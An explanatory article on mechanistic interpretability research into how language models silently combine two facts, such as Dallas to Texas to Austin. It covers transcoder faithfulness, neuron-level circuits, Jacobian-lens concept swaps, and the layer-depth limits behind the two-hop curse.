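The penalty on a transcoder depends on how many features are active at once, so it can stay low even if the transcoder acts as a lookup table, with a separate feature for each combination of inputs. The number of features is still limited, and the researchers acknowledge that lookup may be impractical for language models, which receive far more than 16 inputs.

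The researchers propose adding up the lengths of the decoder vectors separately, which would remove the √2 advantage. In the example above, the penalty for the single feature would be λ tanh(2), or 0.96λ, still much less than 1.52λ. This is consistent with a small experiment by a reader of the study, who tried the change on transcoders for the Qwen 3 models and saw little difference in how active features were spread across layers. Another option is to let features write only to the next few layers. The researchers have not systematically tested either idea.

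### Evidence from language models

Nobody knows a language model's true circuit in advance, so the evidence has to be indirect. The researchers first compared cross-layer and per-layer transcoders they had trained on GPT-2 small. The cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later layers, while the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout. This would be expected if early cross-layer features were replacing later ones.

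They also measured which layers contribute to the most likely next token in graphs for Gemma-2-2B. In the cross-layer graphs, almost all the contributions came from the first two layers, while in the per-layer graphs they built up fairly evenly across the layers. The two sets of transcoders came from different projects, so other differences in training may partly explain this result.

Early features could also dominate legitimately, because cross-layer transcoders were designed to represent information once if the model just carries it forward or amplifies it. A feature that does this correctly can look the same as one that skips a computation.

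The Copenhagen example shows how hard it can be to separate these cases. Merging the repeated Copenhagen features reduces the risk that one missing feature breaks the chain, but it also hides how Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other. Ameisen and colleagues say that if this reinforcement also occurs in the original model, the cross-layer transcoder is mechanistically unfaithful.

The study of step-skipping found a larger disagreement in how Gemma-2-2B completes the MIT software licence. After the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". In the per-layer graph, the main influences on this prediction are features for words related to selling and features for lists of present-tense verbs. The researchers could not find the verb features in the cross-layer graph, where the answer seemed to come almost directly from features in the first two layers.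 The per-layer graph suggests that the model combines general grammar with some memorised text, while the cross-layer graph suggests plain memorisation.

The verb features affect the original model. When the researchers suppressed them, Gemma predicted "selling" instead of "sell", and the same intervention had a similar effect on a made-up licence. The features are therefore unlikely to be artefacts of the per-layer transcoder with no causal role. But this doesn't prove that the per-layer graph is correct overall, and the researchers accept that the cross-layer account of memorisation could be right.

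Readers of the study raised several objections. One argued that a single-layer network could solve the toy task, so it might not matter that the transcoder uses one step. Georg Lange, a co-author, replied that the real circuit has two steps, and a transcoder is supposed to show how the original model solves the task. The same reader suggested that the licence example might just show that the transcoder missed one feature. Lange answered that the training objective encourages such omissions, though he agreed that more cases are needed.

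A third objection was that the study should show the transcoder giving wrong answers on unfamiliar inputs, since these errors are the practical reason to care about faithfulness. Lange agreed that such a test would be useful but considered faithfulness a stronger requirement. Two models could multiply every pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. Testing their answers would not distinguish them, but perturbing their intermediate values could.

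A study of image models supports the point that similar performance can't settle the question. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that cross-layer and per-layer transcoders performed very similarly when they replaced a vision transformer's MLP layers. Both did well when replacing only the late layers and worse when replacing all of them.

*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, tests cross-layer transcoders on a task researchers already partly understood. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 small should complete the year with a number above 11. Earlier work had found neurons that adjust to the starting year, suppressing lower numbers and promoting higher ones. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 features and looked at how the most influential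 ones responded to different starting years.

The transcoder found many relevant features, but they often behaved differently from the neurons. One of the strongest features promoted numbers above about 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even after 1790. Another affected the prediction only when the starting year was 1711, so it looks more like a lookup for a special case. One influential feature even promoted low numbers.

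These narrow features fit the concern that transcoders replace general computations with stored cases. A simpler explanation could be that Goodfire selected the features using only the 1711 prompt. Features selected across many prompts might have looked more like the known neurons. The method also measures each feature's effect in isolation, while several narrow features might work together to make a general comparison.

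### What this means for the Dallas graph

None of these studies tested whether step-skipping affects the Dallas graph, so its effect there can only be inferred. A bias that removes intermediate steps can't explain why Texas features appear. If the cross-layer transcoder had skipped the intermediate step, as it did in the toy network, the graph would have gone directly from "Dallas" and "capital" to "Austin". The Texas features could still be misleading for other reasons, such as a wrong label or an association that doesn't affect the answer, which is why the swap experiments matter.

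But the bias could exaggerate the direct edge from "Dallas" to "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues note that cross-layer transcoders make long-range edges much more prominent. A Dallas feature has a separate decoder vector for each later layer, and its edge to "say Austin" is the sum of these vectors' effects. Some of the vectors might have learned to reproduce the original model's neurons' output in response to Texas. The graph would then count part of an effect that passes through Texas as a direct effect of Dallas.

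The earlier worked example can illustrate this. Suppose that in the original model, the inputs to "say Austin" are the same as before, but the transcoder moves a third of the Texas contribution to the Dallas feature:

| Input to "say Austin" | Original model | Cross-layer graph |
|---|---|---|
| Through Texas | 3 | 2 |
| "Say a capital" | 3 | 3 |
| Directly from Dallas | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 7 | 7 |

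The graph reproduces the total exactly, but it shows the shortcut at twice its actual strength and as equal in strength to the route through Texas.

Suppressing the Texas features might not reveal this mistake. Setting them to zero would remove only the 2 units that the transcoder assigns to them, as the graph predicts. The remaining input of 5 would keep "say Austin" above its threshold of 4.5. Removing the model's whole Texas step would leave an input of 4 and turn "say Austin" off. This could be one reason the researchers often had to set features to negative values to change an answer, besides the errors and redundant mechanisms they suspect.

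The direct edge could also reflect a real shortcut, which would be useful if the two cities are strongly associated. The graph does not establish how strong this shortcut is or how much it contributes to the answer. To measure both, researchers need to change the model's representation of Texas without relying on how a cross-layer transcoder divides it up.

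## Evidence for the intermediate step from other models and methods

The Haiku experiments all depend on one model, one set of features and one team's decisions about which features to group under "Texas". If the Texas step is an artifact of cross-layer transcoders, it should disappear when researchers use a different method.

Patel and colleagues also used attribution graphs, but for a different model, Gemma-2-2B. Nearly all their graphs contained a group of features for the unstated place, so the intermediate step isn't peculiar to Haiku or to cross-layer features. But a group in a graph may have no effect on the answer, and per-layer transcoders can also learn steps that differ from the model's own. Other researchers have avoided both problems by changing the model's activity directly, without a transcoder.

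### Tracing the circuit in raw neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the Dallas circuit in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta. The circuit's nodes are the model's own MLP neurons, so it has no error nodes and doesn't rely on an auxiliary network that might reach the answer through different steps from the model's.

Most researchers had stopped building circuits from neurons because neurons are polysemantic and seemed to give very large circuits. Arora and colleagues argue that the circuits were large partly because earlier comparisons measured the vector an MLP layer writes to the residual stream instead of the activity of the neurons inside it. They tested both on sentences where the model has to choose between a singular and a plural verb, and using neuron activity made the circuits about 100 times smaller.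 With a better method for scoring neurons, about 200 of them reproduced nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb, and the preference nearly vanished without them.

The scoring method, RelP, gives each neuron this score:

$$\mathrm{score}(v) = v\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

Here *v* is the neuron's activation and *m* is the sum of the logits of the five most likely next tokens. The derivative measures how quickly *m* changes as *v* changes. RelP treats attention patterns and normalisation denominators as constants when calculating the derivative, as attribution graphs do.

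RelP makes one further adjustment for Llama's neurons, because each neuron multiplies two numbers computed from the residual stream. If these numbers are 3 and 4, their product is 12. The derivative with respect to the first number is 4, so its contribution is 3 × 4 = 12. The second number's contribution is also 4 × 3 = 12, so the total is 24, twice the actual product. RelP therefore halves the derivative at each multiplication.

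The researchers wrote 50 questions of the form "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and started the model's reply with "Answer:". On the Dallas question, they found 257 neurons whose scores were at least 0.5% of the total of the five logits. From these, they picked 23 neurons with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into the same six groups as in the Haiku graph:

| Group | Neurons | Layers | Some of the descriptions |
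|---|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" | 2 | 0 and 5 | mainly Houston; various places in Texas |
| "state" | 6 | 0 to 21 | the word in several languages; statehood |
| "capital" | 6 | 3 to 20 | the word in several languages; Washington, D.C. |
| Texas | 2 | 6 and 21 | Texas |
| "say a capital" | 4 | 17 to 23 | all mention "capital" |
| "say Austin" | 3 | 30 and 31 | words ending in "un" |

The order of the neurons across layers fits the two-step explanation. The Dallas neurons come first, a Texas neuron follows in layer 6, and the neurons that promote "Austin" are in the last two of the model's 32 layers. But the boundary between the Dallas and Texas groups is unclear, because a neuron in the Dallas group that responds to various places in Texas may already represent the state.

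They then multiplied the activations in each group by a factor between −4 and 4 and let the rest of the model run normally. This changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". When they suppressed the Texas neurons, the model named the capitals of other states. This supports the Texas step more directly than suppressing "Dallas" would, because suppressing the Texas neurons leaves any direct route from Dallas to Austin in place.

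This evidence is weaker because Arora and colleagues selected one factor for each group, so the result could depend on a strongly negative factor, as in the Haiku experiments. Negative factors are somewhat less artificial here than for transcoder features, since a Llama neuron can have negative values on ordinary text. However, these often occur on a completely different kind of text from its positive values, so reversing a neuron may add an unrelated signal.

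The selection of neurons is another weakness. The researchers knew which six groups Lindsey and colleagues had found, and they chose about one neuron in eleven by hand. Two very different methods gave the same groups, which is striking, but someone looking for a Texas group among 257 neurons has a good chance of finding one. The researchers also excluded 12 neurons that appeared in every task they studied and at many token positions, because these seemed to have no specific role.

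The most systematic test covered all 50 questions and changed only one neuron, the highest-scoring one in the "say a capital" group. This neuron is in layer 23, and its description is the word "is" in statements about state capitals. The researchers varied its activation from zero to twice its normal value. This changed the top answer from the capital to the state in most examples, so the model would say "Texas" instead of "Austin".

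Arora and colleagues take this as evidence that the model has an internal step from states to capitals. The result shows that a very small part of the network can determine whether the model gives the state or its capital. But the question asks about "the state containing Dallas", so "Texas" is also an obvious wrong answer, and a model could give it without having used Texas to find Austin.

### Groups formed by an algorithm

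In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and two of the same colleagues remove most of the human judgement. An algorithm sorts the neurons for all the capitals questions into 64 groups, and language models write the labels. The researchers still choose the number of groups.

They also tested whether labels are accurate. A second language model is given only a group's label and predicts which words in the prompt drive the group and which answers the group promotes. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the measured values. For the hand-picked Texas group from the earlier study, a human expert's label scored 0.93 for the words and 0.95 for the answers. The labels from a language model scored 0.87 and almost 1. The "say Austin" labels scored much lower, between 0.44 and 0.67. A good score means that the label "Texas" describes what the group does on questions about capitals, though the group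 may do something else in other texts.

The researchers then switched off each of the algorithm's groups by setting its neurons to zero. This avoids the problem with negative factors. They report the effects on three questions, whose correct answers are Austin, Sacramento and Atlanta:

| Group switched off | Texas question | California question | Georgia question |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated state | Austin 96.5% | Sacramento 93.0% | Georgia 62.9%, Atlanta 33.8% |
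| The city and its state | Austin 52.7%, Oklahoma 22.1%, Atlanta 11.8% | Sacramento 89.1%, "Los" 7.3% | Georgia 75.8%, Atlanta 5.5%, Columbia 4.9% |
| Names of capitals | Texas 93.4% | California 87.1% | Georgia 96.5% |

On the Dallas question, switching off the city and state group made the model give "Austin" a much lower probability. The main alternatives were "Atlanta", another state capital, and "Oklahoma", probably the first token of "Oklahoma City". This resembles the result in Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose output also shifted to other state capitals.

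The algorithm put Dallas and Texas into a single group, so this experiment can't test the intermediate step separately. "Austin" also remained the most likely answer, perhaps because the group contains only some of the neurons that represent the place, or because other parts of the model provide the same information.

The effect on the California question was tiny, which suggests that the algorithm's groups miss much of the computation in some cases. On the Georgia question, the model ranked the state above its capital even with an unrelated group switched off, so it had apparently identified the right state but was failing to complete the second step. Switching off the Georgia group made "Atlanta" much less likely and raised "Columbia", the capital of neighbouring South Carolina, to almost the same level.

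Removing the group for names of capitals had the most consistent effect. The model named the correct state on all three questions, in line with the single-neuron experiment.

### The logit lens and the Jacobian lens

Researchers can also look for Texas without dividing the model's activity into neurons or features. One technique, the logit lens, multiplies the residual stream at a middle layer by the unembedding matrix, which gives a score for every token as if the model stopped there. This is possible because the residual stream has the same number of dimensions at every layer. If "Texas" got a high score halfway through a run on the Dallas prompt, that would suggest that the model represents Texas at that point.

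The logit lens relies on a direction in the residual stream meaning the same thing at every layer. This is roughly true in late layers, but in earlier ones the model may represent a concept in a direction that the unembedding matrix doesn't map to the corresponding tokens.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this with the Jacobian lens. They measure how a small change to the residual stream at layer ℓ affects the final layer, and average the result:

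$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the vector at layer ℓ and position *t*, and $h_{\mathrm{final},t'}$ is the final vector at the same or a later position *t′*. The average covers many positions in 1,000 varied prompts and gives one matrix for each layer. To read a vector, the researchers multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's usual last steps:

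$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right)$$

$W_U$ is the unembedding matrix and "norm" is the model's rescaling of the vector. The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, so the vector goes to the last steps unchanged.

A two-dimensional model illustrates the difference. Suppose a middle layer represents Texas as (1, 0), but the unembedding matrix computes the score for "Texas" from the second number, so the logit lens gives "Texas" a score of 0. If later layers usually add a copy of the first number to the second, multiplying by the Jacobian turns (1, 0) into (1, 1), and "Texas" gets a score of 1.

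Researchers average over many prompts because they want to know what a vector tends to make the model say in general, not just its effect in one context. An attribution graph, by contrast, describes a single prompt. The Jacobian lens can't memorise a particular input the way a transcoder can, but it treats the rest of the model as one fixed linear step and only has directions for concepts that are single tokens.

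Gurnee and colleagues gave Anthropic's models prompts such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model answers "8", and in the middle layers the lens shows "spider", a word that is in neither the prompt nor the answer. On the arithmetic prompt "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the lens shows the intermediate results in the right order. In Claude Opus 4.5, 21 is the top token about 71% of the way through the model, 42 reaches the top about eight percentage points later, and the answer, 49, reaches it only in the final layers. Patching experiments gave the same order.

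The choice of lens can determine whether an intermediate step is visible. The tuned lens uses a linear map for each layer, trained to predict the model's output. Gurnee and colleagues found that on questions with an unspoken step, it tends to show the answer and miss the step. They recommend the Jacobian lens or the simpler logit lens instead, although the Jacobian lens is hard to interpret in roughly the first third of the model.

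If the lens showed "Texas" on the Dallas question, the result would still be ambiguous. The lens measures what the model is disposed to say, and the experiments on Llama show that "Texas" can also be a competing answer. Researchers therefore have to change the intermediate concept and check whether the answer changes to match.

### Swapping an unspoken concept

The Jacobian lens gives each token a direction in the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues use two of these directions to replace one concept with another. For a source $v_s$ and a target $v_t$, they form the matrix $V = [v_s\; v_t]$, use its pseudoinverse $V^{\dagger}$ to calculate how strongly each direction is present, and exchange the two values:

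$$c = V^{\dagger}h, \qquad h_{\mathrm{new}} = h + V\left(\sigma(c)-c\right)$$

The function σ swaps the two entries of *c*. If "spider" has a value of 5 and "ant" has a value of 1, "spider" gets 1 and "ant" gets 5. The rest of the vector stays the same. The researchers made this change at every token position, and the model's top answer changed from "8" to "6", the number of legs on an ant.

The experiment was repeated on 50 two-hop questions, with each replacement concept chosen at random from the same category as the original. The answer that matched the new concept became the most likely in 54% of cases in Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% of cases in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. A failed swap doesn't mean that the model had no intermediate step. The lens direction might not match the model's own representation well enough, or a shortcut might still produce the original answer.

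As with the Haiku swaps, the direction for "ant" might already contain some of the answer "6". To test this, Gurnee and colleagues compared swapping the intermediate concepts with swapping the answers directly, at different depths. If the intermediate swap worked only because it inserted the answer, both should take effect at the same depth. The intermediate swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17%. This is good evidence that the model usually uses the intermediate concept before it has the answer, though a median can't rule out a contribution from the answer in individual cases.

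The researchers also checked whether the result depends on having found the concept with the lens. For each intermediate concept, they averaged the model's activity over prompts that hint at it in different ways, and subtracted the average over all such concepts. They then split the resulting vector into a part that a combination of up to 25 lens directions can reproduce and a remainder. Swapping the different parts on 90 two-hop questions gave these results:

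| What the researchers swapped | New answer came first |
|---|---|
| The lens directions for the two concepts | 60% |
| The part that lens directions reproduce | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the lens part held at its normal values | 6% |

The part of the vector that lens directions reproduce typically accounts for only 10–15% of its variation but has most of the effect on the answer. Much of the activity that identifies an intermediate concept therefore seems to do little for the second step. A classifier that detects Texas might rely mainly on that activity, which is another reason not to treat detecting a concept as evidence that the model uses it.

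Even a concept the lens shows clearly may not affect what the model does. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model eight short passages and swapped the name of each passage's language for another. For a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the readings whether the model had to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, or simply continue the text. After a swap to "French", the model called the passage French and named Victor Hugo as the author, but it still continued the passage in Spanish. The model evidently had enough other information to write Spanish without using the concept the lens had found.

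Multi-step questions seem to depend on these concepts more than simple recall does. The researchers suppressed the ten most active lens directions at each position, except those for words the model was already likely to say. Anthropic reports that models could still speak fluently and recall simple facts but lost more complex abilities. If answering a two-hop question worked just like recalling one fact, it should have been unaffected too. However, suppressing so many directions at once could interfere with difficult tasks for several reasons, so the individual swaps are stronger evidence.

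All these swaps were on Anthropic's own models. Neuronpedia provides Jacobian lens readings for open models, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

### One concept for several questions

A general representation of a place should help answer more than one question. If the model had a separate representation for each combination, such as "France when someone asks for its capital", changing one would affect only that question. Anthropic says that once "France" is present in the right form, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent.

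Gurnee and colleagues tested this by changing "France" to "China" in prompts such as "the capital of France is". The same swap made the model give China's capital, language or continent, depending on the question. They extended the experiment to countries, months, animals and number words, using four kinds of question and 12 pairs of source and target concepts per category, for a total of 192 swaps (4 × 4 × 12).

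The expected answer came first in 76 of the 192 cases, or 40%. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101, or 53%. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. They were also more successful when the original concept was strongly present in the lens beforehand. The poor results for numbers could mean that the model calculates with small numbers in some other way, or just that the lens directions for number words don't match the ones the model uses.

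This evidence about the second hop shows that a model can use the same representation of a country to answer different questions, as one would expect if "France" is an input for questions about both capitals and languages. But the prompts name the country, whereas in the Dallas example the model first has to work out that the state is Texas.

### Puzzles that state neither relation

*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) tests both hops with a different kind of task. One prompt is "Sydney, Canberra. Nantes, Paris. Oshawa,", which the model should continue with "Ottawa". The prompt contains no instructions or country names, so the model has to work out from the examples that it should go from a city to its country and then to that country's capital.

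The researchers used Gemma-2-27B, a much larger version of Gemma-2-2B. Their puzzles start from cities, universities or landmarks in more than 40 countries, with over 400 possible starting points of each type. The answer is a capital or a telephone calling code. The model needs more examples for these puzzles than for similar single-step ones, but it is highly accurate with 20.

The main experiment relies on puzzles that can share a country but have different types of answer. The correct completion of "Lausanne, Bern. Okinawa, Tokyo. Florence," is the capital of Italy, and that of "Shenzhen, 86. Nantes, 33. Oshawa," is the calling code of Canada. The researchers record the output of certain attention heads at the end of the second prompt and copy it to the same heads during a run on the first. If that output represents the country, the model should answer "Ottawa", which is not the correct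 answer to either prompt.

The copied activity comes from a prompt that asks for a number, so it is less likely to already contain the answer. It would be surprising if it promoted the name of a capital just as strongly, although a representation of Canada might promote "Ottawa" slightly in any context.

The researchers measure the effect of a group of heads with this formula:

$$\bar\Delta = \frac{\Delta_{\mathrm{normal}}-\Delta_{\mathrm{patched}}}{\Delta_{\mathrm{normal}}}$$

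Each Δ is the average gap between the logit for the original answer and the logit for the other country's capital. If the gap is normally 10 and falls to 2, the result is 0.8. A result above 1 would mean the other capital had a higher logit than the original answer on average.

A few heads had much larger effects than the rest, especially heads 30 and 31 in layer 24. In one set of experiments, the researchers copied the output of these two heads from puzzles about universities and calling codes to puzzles about cities and capitals. The capital of the country in the first puzzle then entered the model's top ten answers at least 73% of the time and ranked first more than 40% of the time. Before the change, it typically ranked in the hundreds or thousands.

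The researchers also compared the output of these heads on 120 prompts about Italy and Spain. The outputs were similar for prompts about the same country, whatever the starting point and the type of answer. The outputs of other heads, mostly in deeper layers, depended on whether the puzzle asked for a capital or a calling code. These outputs stayed similar when the researchers shuffled the answers in the examples, which kept the capitals or calling codes in the prompt but removed the consistent relation. This looks like the two branches in the Haiku graph, where one determines the place and the other the type of answer.

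The experiments can't show where the model first identifies the country, because the researchers changed activity only at the last position of the prompt. They describe the heads in layer 24 as resolving the country, but the model may already have identified Canada at "Oshawa", in which case the heads would only move that information to where it is needed. The success rates come from the pair of heads with the strongest effects, so they don't measure how much other heads contribute.

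The method also identifies which heads carry information about the country, which is part of what the Dallas graph leaves out by fixing attention patterns. The MLP layers at the last position had smaller effects. Those that mattered came after the heads in layer 24 and mostly represented the type of answer.

The intermediate step became more important as the number of examples increased. Copying the two heads' output often changed the answer with 20 examples but usually had little effect with two. Even with two examples, the heads separated different countries somewhat, so the model could represent the relevant concept without making much use of it, as with the Spanish passages.

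The researchers found weaker evidence of the same mechanism in puzzles about companies, such as going from a product to the city where its maker is headquartered. They also repeated the country experiments on Gemma-2-2B, which was much less accurate than the larger model and whose heads had a weak and noisy version of the same effect. Together with Patel and colleagues' graphs for the same model, this suggests that small models may readily form an intermediate step when a question states both relations, but have difficulty using one when they must infer the relations from examples.

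## When models can combine two facts silently

Most experiments on the intermediate step use questions that the model already answers correctly, so they don't show how often models succeed. A model may correctly answer which state Dallas is in and what the capital of Texas is, but still fail a question that needs both facts. Researchers call this the compositionality gap.

### How often models succeed

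An early study, *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, looked for traces of the bridge entity in a set of two-hop questions called TwoHopFact. Summarising its results in *Distributional reasoning in LLMs*, Shalev, Feder and Goldstein (2024) say that the model's activity at the phrase describing the bridge entity gave that entity a higher probability than in prompts that did not refer to it. "The state containing Dallas" should therefore favour "Texas" more than "the state containing Chicago" does. They add that changing the activity to raise this probability also affected the final answer.

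Some of the same researchers then asked how often models succeed when no shortcut is available. For *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* they built a test set, SOCRATES, which leaves out questions whose source entity and answer might have appeared together in training. They also removed cases where a model could guess the answer or get it from part of the question. The best models combined the facts in 80% of cases when the bridge entity was a country, but in only 5% when it was a year.

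The Dallas question would not qualify for this test set, because "Dallas" and "Austin" occur together in many texts. Its bridge entity is a US state, which is more like a country than a year, so the higher figure is probably the better guide. The figures may differ because training texts state many facts about each country, such as its capital, leader and currency, but rarely describe years in this way.

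Other tests do not screen out shortcuts so strictly, but they show how success changes with the number of hops. *Layer-Order Inversion* uses MQuAKE, a benchmark of questions with two to four hops, and records whether a model knows each separate fact. Its counts give the following success rates for questions where the model knew all the facts:

| Model | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
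| GPT-J-6B | 44% (233 of 531) | 27% (133 of 499) | 19% (42 of 220) |
| Llama3-8B | 59% (609 of 1,029) | 41% (330 of 807) | 41% (275 of 672) |

More recent measurements on models of this size are similar. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, found that three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered 51–55% of two-hop questions from MQuAKE without a chain of thought.

Even smaller models can answer about half of these combined questions correctly if the facts are very familiar. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three models with between 1 and 2 billion parameters on 20 chains, such as Eiffel Tower to France to Paris. The models knew almost every separate fact but answered only 11 or 12 of the combined questions correctly on the first phrasing. Their wrong answers typically named the bridge entity, such as "Denmark" when asked for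 the capital of Hamlet's country. This suggests that the first hop had worked and the second had not, as with the Llama model that answered "Texas" when researchers disabled its neurons for capitals.

The gap persists in larger models. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies that found it in models with up to 175 billion parameters and in recent Claude, Gemini and Mistral models.

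### Facts learned separately

When a model learned its facts from the internet, nobody can be certain that the answer never appeared next to the source entity. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) avoided this problem by using fictional facts in the first version of the study now called *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. They fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B Instruct and GPT-4o on these facts, then asked two-hop questions about them. Since no other text contains the facts, any performance above chance must come from combining them.

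The models could combine the facts if they wrote out the intermediate step. Without writing it out, they succeeded if the two facts had appeared together in training or were both in the prompt. When they had learned the facts from separate documents, they failed completely. This failure became known as the "two-hop curse".

The study is also relevant to oversight, because if models could not combine facts silently at all, they would have to write out their reasoning for many complex tasks, and people could read it. But the result concerns facts that a model learned late, from a small amount of text. Claude 3.5 Haiku's main training data almost certainly contained "Dallas", "Texas" and "Austin" together many times, so its success on the Dallas prompt doesn't contradict the finding.

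### Why the first hop has to finish early

Within one forward pass, information can only move from earlier layers to later ones. A model therefore has to complete the steps of a two-hop question in a certain order of depth:

1. At "Dallas", some layer retrieves "Texas" and adds it to the residual stream.
2. If the second hop happens at another position, an attention head carries this information there.
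3. A later layer that holds facts about Texas uses it to retrieve "Austin".
4. The remaining layers turn the result into a prediction.

Suppose a model retrieves "Texas" at layer 20 but stores the capital of Texas only at layer 15. It can answer "What is the capital of Texas?" because "Texas" is in the question, so layer 15 can use it to retrieve "Austin". On the Dallas question, the model retrieves "Texas" five layers too late, so it can't combine the two facts even though it stores both. Writing "Texas" first in a chain of thought would solve the problem.

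Biran and colleagues tested this explanation in *Hopping Too Late* with a method called back-patching. They run the model on a question, save the vector at some position after a late layer, and run the model again with this vector in place of the one at an earlier layer:

$$h_i^{\ell_1} \leftarrow h_i^{\ell_2}, \qquad \ell_1 < \ell_2$$

In the example above, researchers could copy the vector at "Dallas" from layer 20 to layer 10. Layer 15 would then receive a vector that already contains "Texas" and could retrieve "Austin". *Layer-Order Inversion* reports that back-patching improves performance on multi-hop questions. The method adds no information from outside the model, so the improvement suggests that the model had the required knowledge but at the wrong depth.

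Back-patching also gives the model extra computation, because the copied vector passes through some layers twice, so the improvement doesn't prove that the model had identified the bridge entity too late. *Layer-Order Inversion* offers another explanation, that the copied vector makes the model more likely to recall the answer itself in early layers.

A test by Shi more precisely controls what enters the model. Shi starts with a question like "Who is the head of state of the country of citizenship of [person]?" At the last token of the country's description, Shi replaces the model's vector with the one it has after reading the country's name in "This is about [country]." Repeating the replacement at different layers shows how early the country must be available for the second hop.

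The replacement worked at layers 2 to 10 in Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, and at layers 6 to 12 in Qwen3-8B. There it raised second-hop accuracy from 3–6% to 20–26%. Naming the country in the question gave only 22–34%, so the replacement recovered most of the possible benefit. It failed at late layers, as expected from the depth constraint.

The second hop also continues for many layers after it starts. Shi blocked all attention to the bridge position from a chosen layer onwards and found that the earliest layer at which the model kept at least 90% of its correct answers was layer 24 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 18 in Llama-3-8B. "Texas first, Austin second" may therefore describe when each step starts, with the model still using its representation of Texas while support for "Austin" builds up.

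### Facts a model can state but not use

Shi uses this result to explain the two-hop curse. Fine-tuning trains a model to output a new fact, and changes in the late layers are enough for that. But the second hop requires a vector for the bridge entity in much earlier layers, in the form it would have if the entity's name had just appeared in the input.

To test this, Shi gave models new facts, for example that a person is now a citizen of Japan, and asked 213 two-hop questions that depended on them. The models stated the new facts correctly 97–100% of the time but got only about 30% of the two-hop questions right. In 25–56% of their errors, they gave the new bridge entity as the answer, such as "Japan" when asked for a head of state.

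After fine-tuning, the model's vector at the description still resembled its vector for the old country. At layer 24 of Qwen2.5-7B, Shi measured the distance between the vector at the description and the model's usual vector for the new entity. Learning the fact through fine-tuning increased this distance slightly, from 0.70 to 0.79.

Replacing this vector with the usual one for the new entity raised accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B from 21–28% to 54–55%. Substituting the vector for the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. The rest of the model was unchanged, so it must already have been able to perform the second hop.

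Shi then added a term to the training objective that corrects the mismatch:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{read}} = \frac{\|h_t(d(s)) - e_t(o)\|^2}{\|e_t(o)\|^2}$$

Here $h_t(d(s))$ is the vector at the end of a description such as "the country of citizenship of" the person *s*, and $e_t(o)$ is the vector the original model has when it reads the name of the new entity *o*. Both come from layer *t*, where the second hop finishes using the bridge. The term is zero when the two vectors are identical. Another term keeps descriptions of other people unchanged. The training data contains no two-hop questions, but accuracy on them rose considerably:

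| Model | Original facts | New facts, ordinary fine-tuning | New facts, with the added terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54% | 30% | 71% |
| Llama-3-8B | 51% | 30% | 62% |
| Qwen3-8B | 52% | 30% | 63% |

With the added terms, the models combined new facts more often than facts from their original training. A model's original knowledge may therefore have the same weakness to a lesser degree. A model might complete "Dallas is in the state of" with "Texas" and still not represent Texas early enough, or in a suitable form, to retrieve the capital. The features active on the Dallas prompt suggest that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents Texas in a usable form, but it may not do the same for every city whose state it knows.

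### How models learn to combine facts

Researchers can study the origin of this ability by training small transformers on invented worlds, where they control every fact. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, an 8-layer model learned a large set of single facts. Its training data also contained two-hop examples, but the researchers built these from only some of the facts. The other facts appeared only on their own. After training, they tested the model on new combinations:

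| First fact | Second fact | Result |
|---|---|---|
| used in two-hop training | used in two-hop training | eventually perfect |
| seen only on its own | used in two-hop training | improves later in training |
| used in two-hop training | seen only on its own | fails |
| seen only on its own | seen only on its own | fails |

The model can thus handle a fact it has never practised in a two-hop example when that fact is the first hop, but not when it is the second. The researchers explain this by where the model finds the answer. For a single fact, the first five layers find it, and the upper layers only convert it into an output. A linear map fitted to the vectors after layer 5 reproduces the final vectors almost exactly.

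On a two-hop question, the lower layers find the bridge entity and the upper layers have to retrieve a second fact about it. If the model has seen this fact only on its own, training never required the upper layers to retrieve it. Ordinary training doesn't give the model a second copy of each fact in later layers, which explains the depth constraint.

Two experiments support this explanation. When the researchers trained the upper layers on the missing facts, using the model's internal vectors as inputs instead of words, the model did much better on the combinations it had failed. They also built a looped model, which runs the same layers twice so that the second hop can use the layers that already hold the facts. It succeeded on all four kinds of combination.

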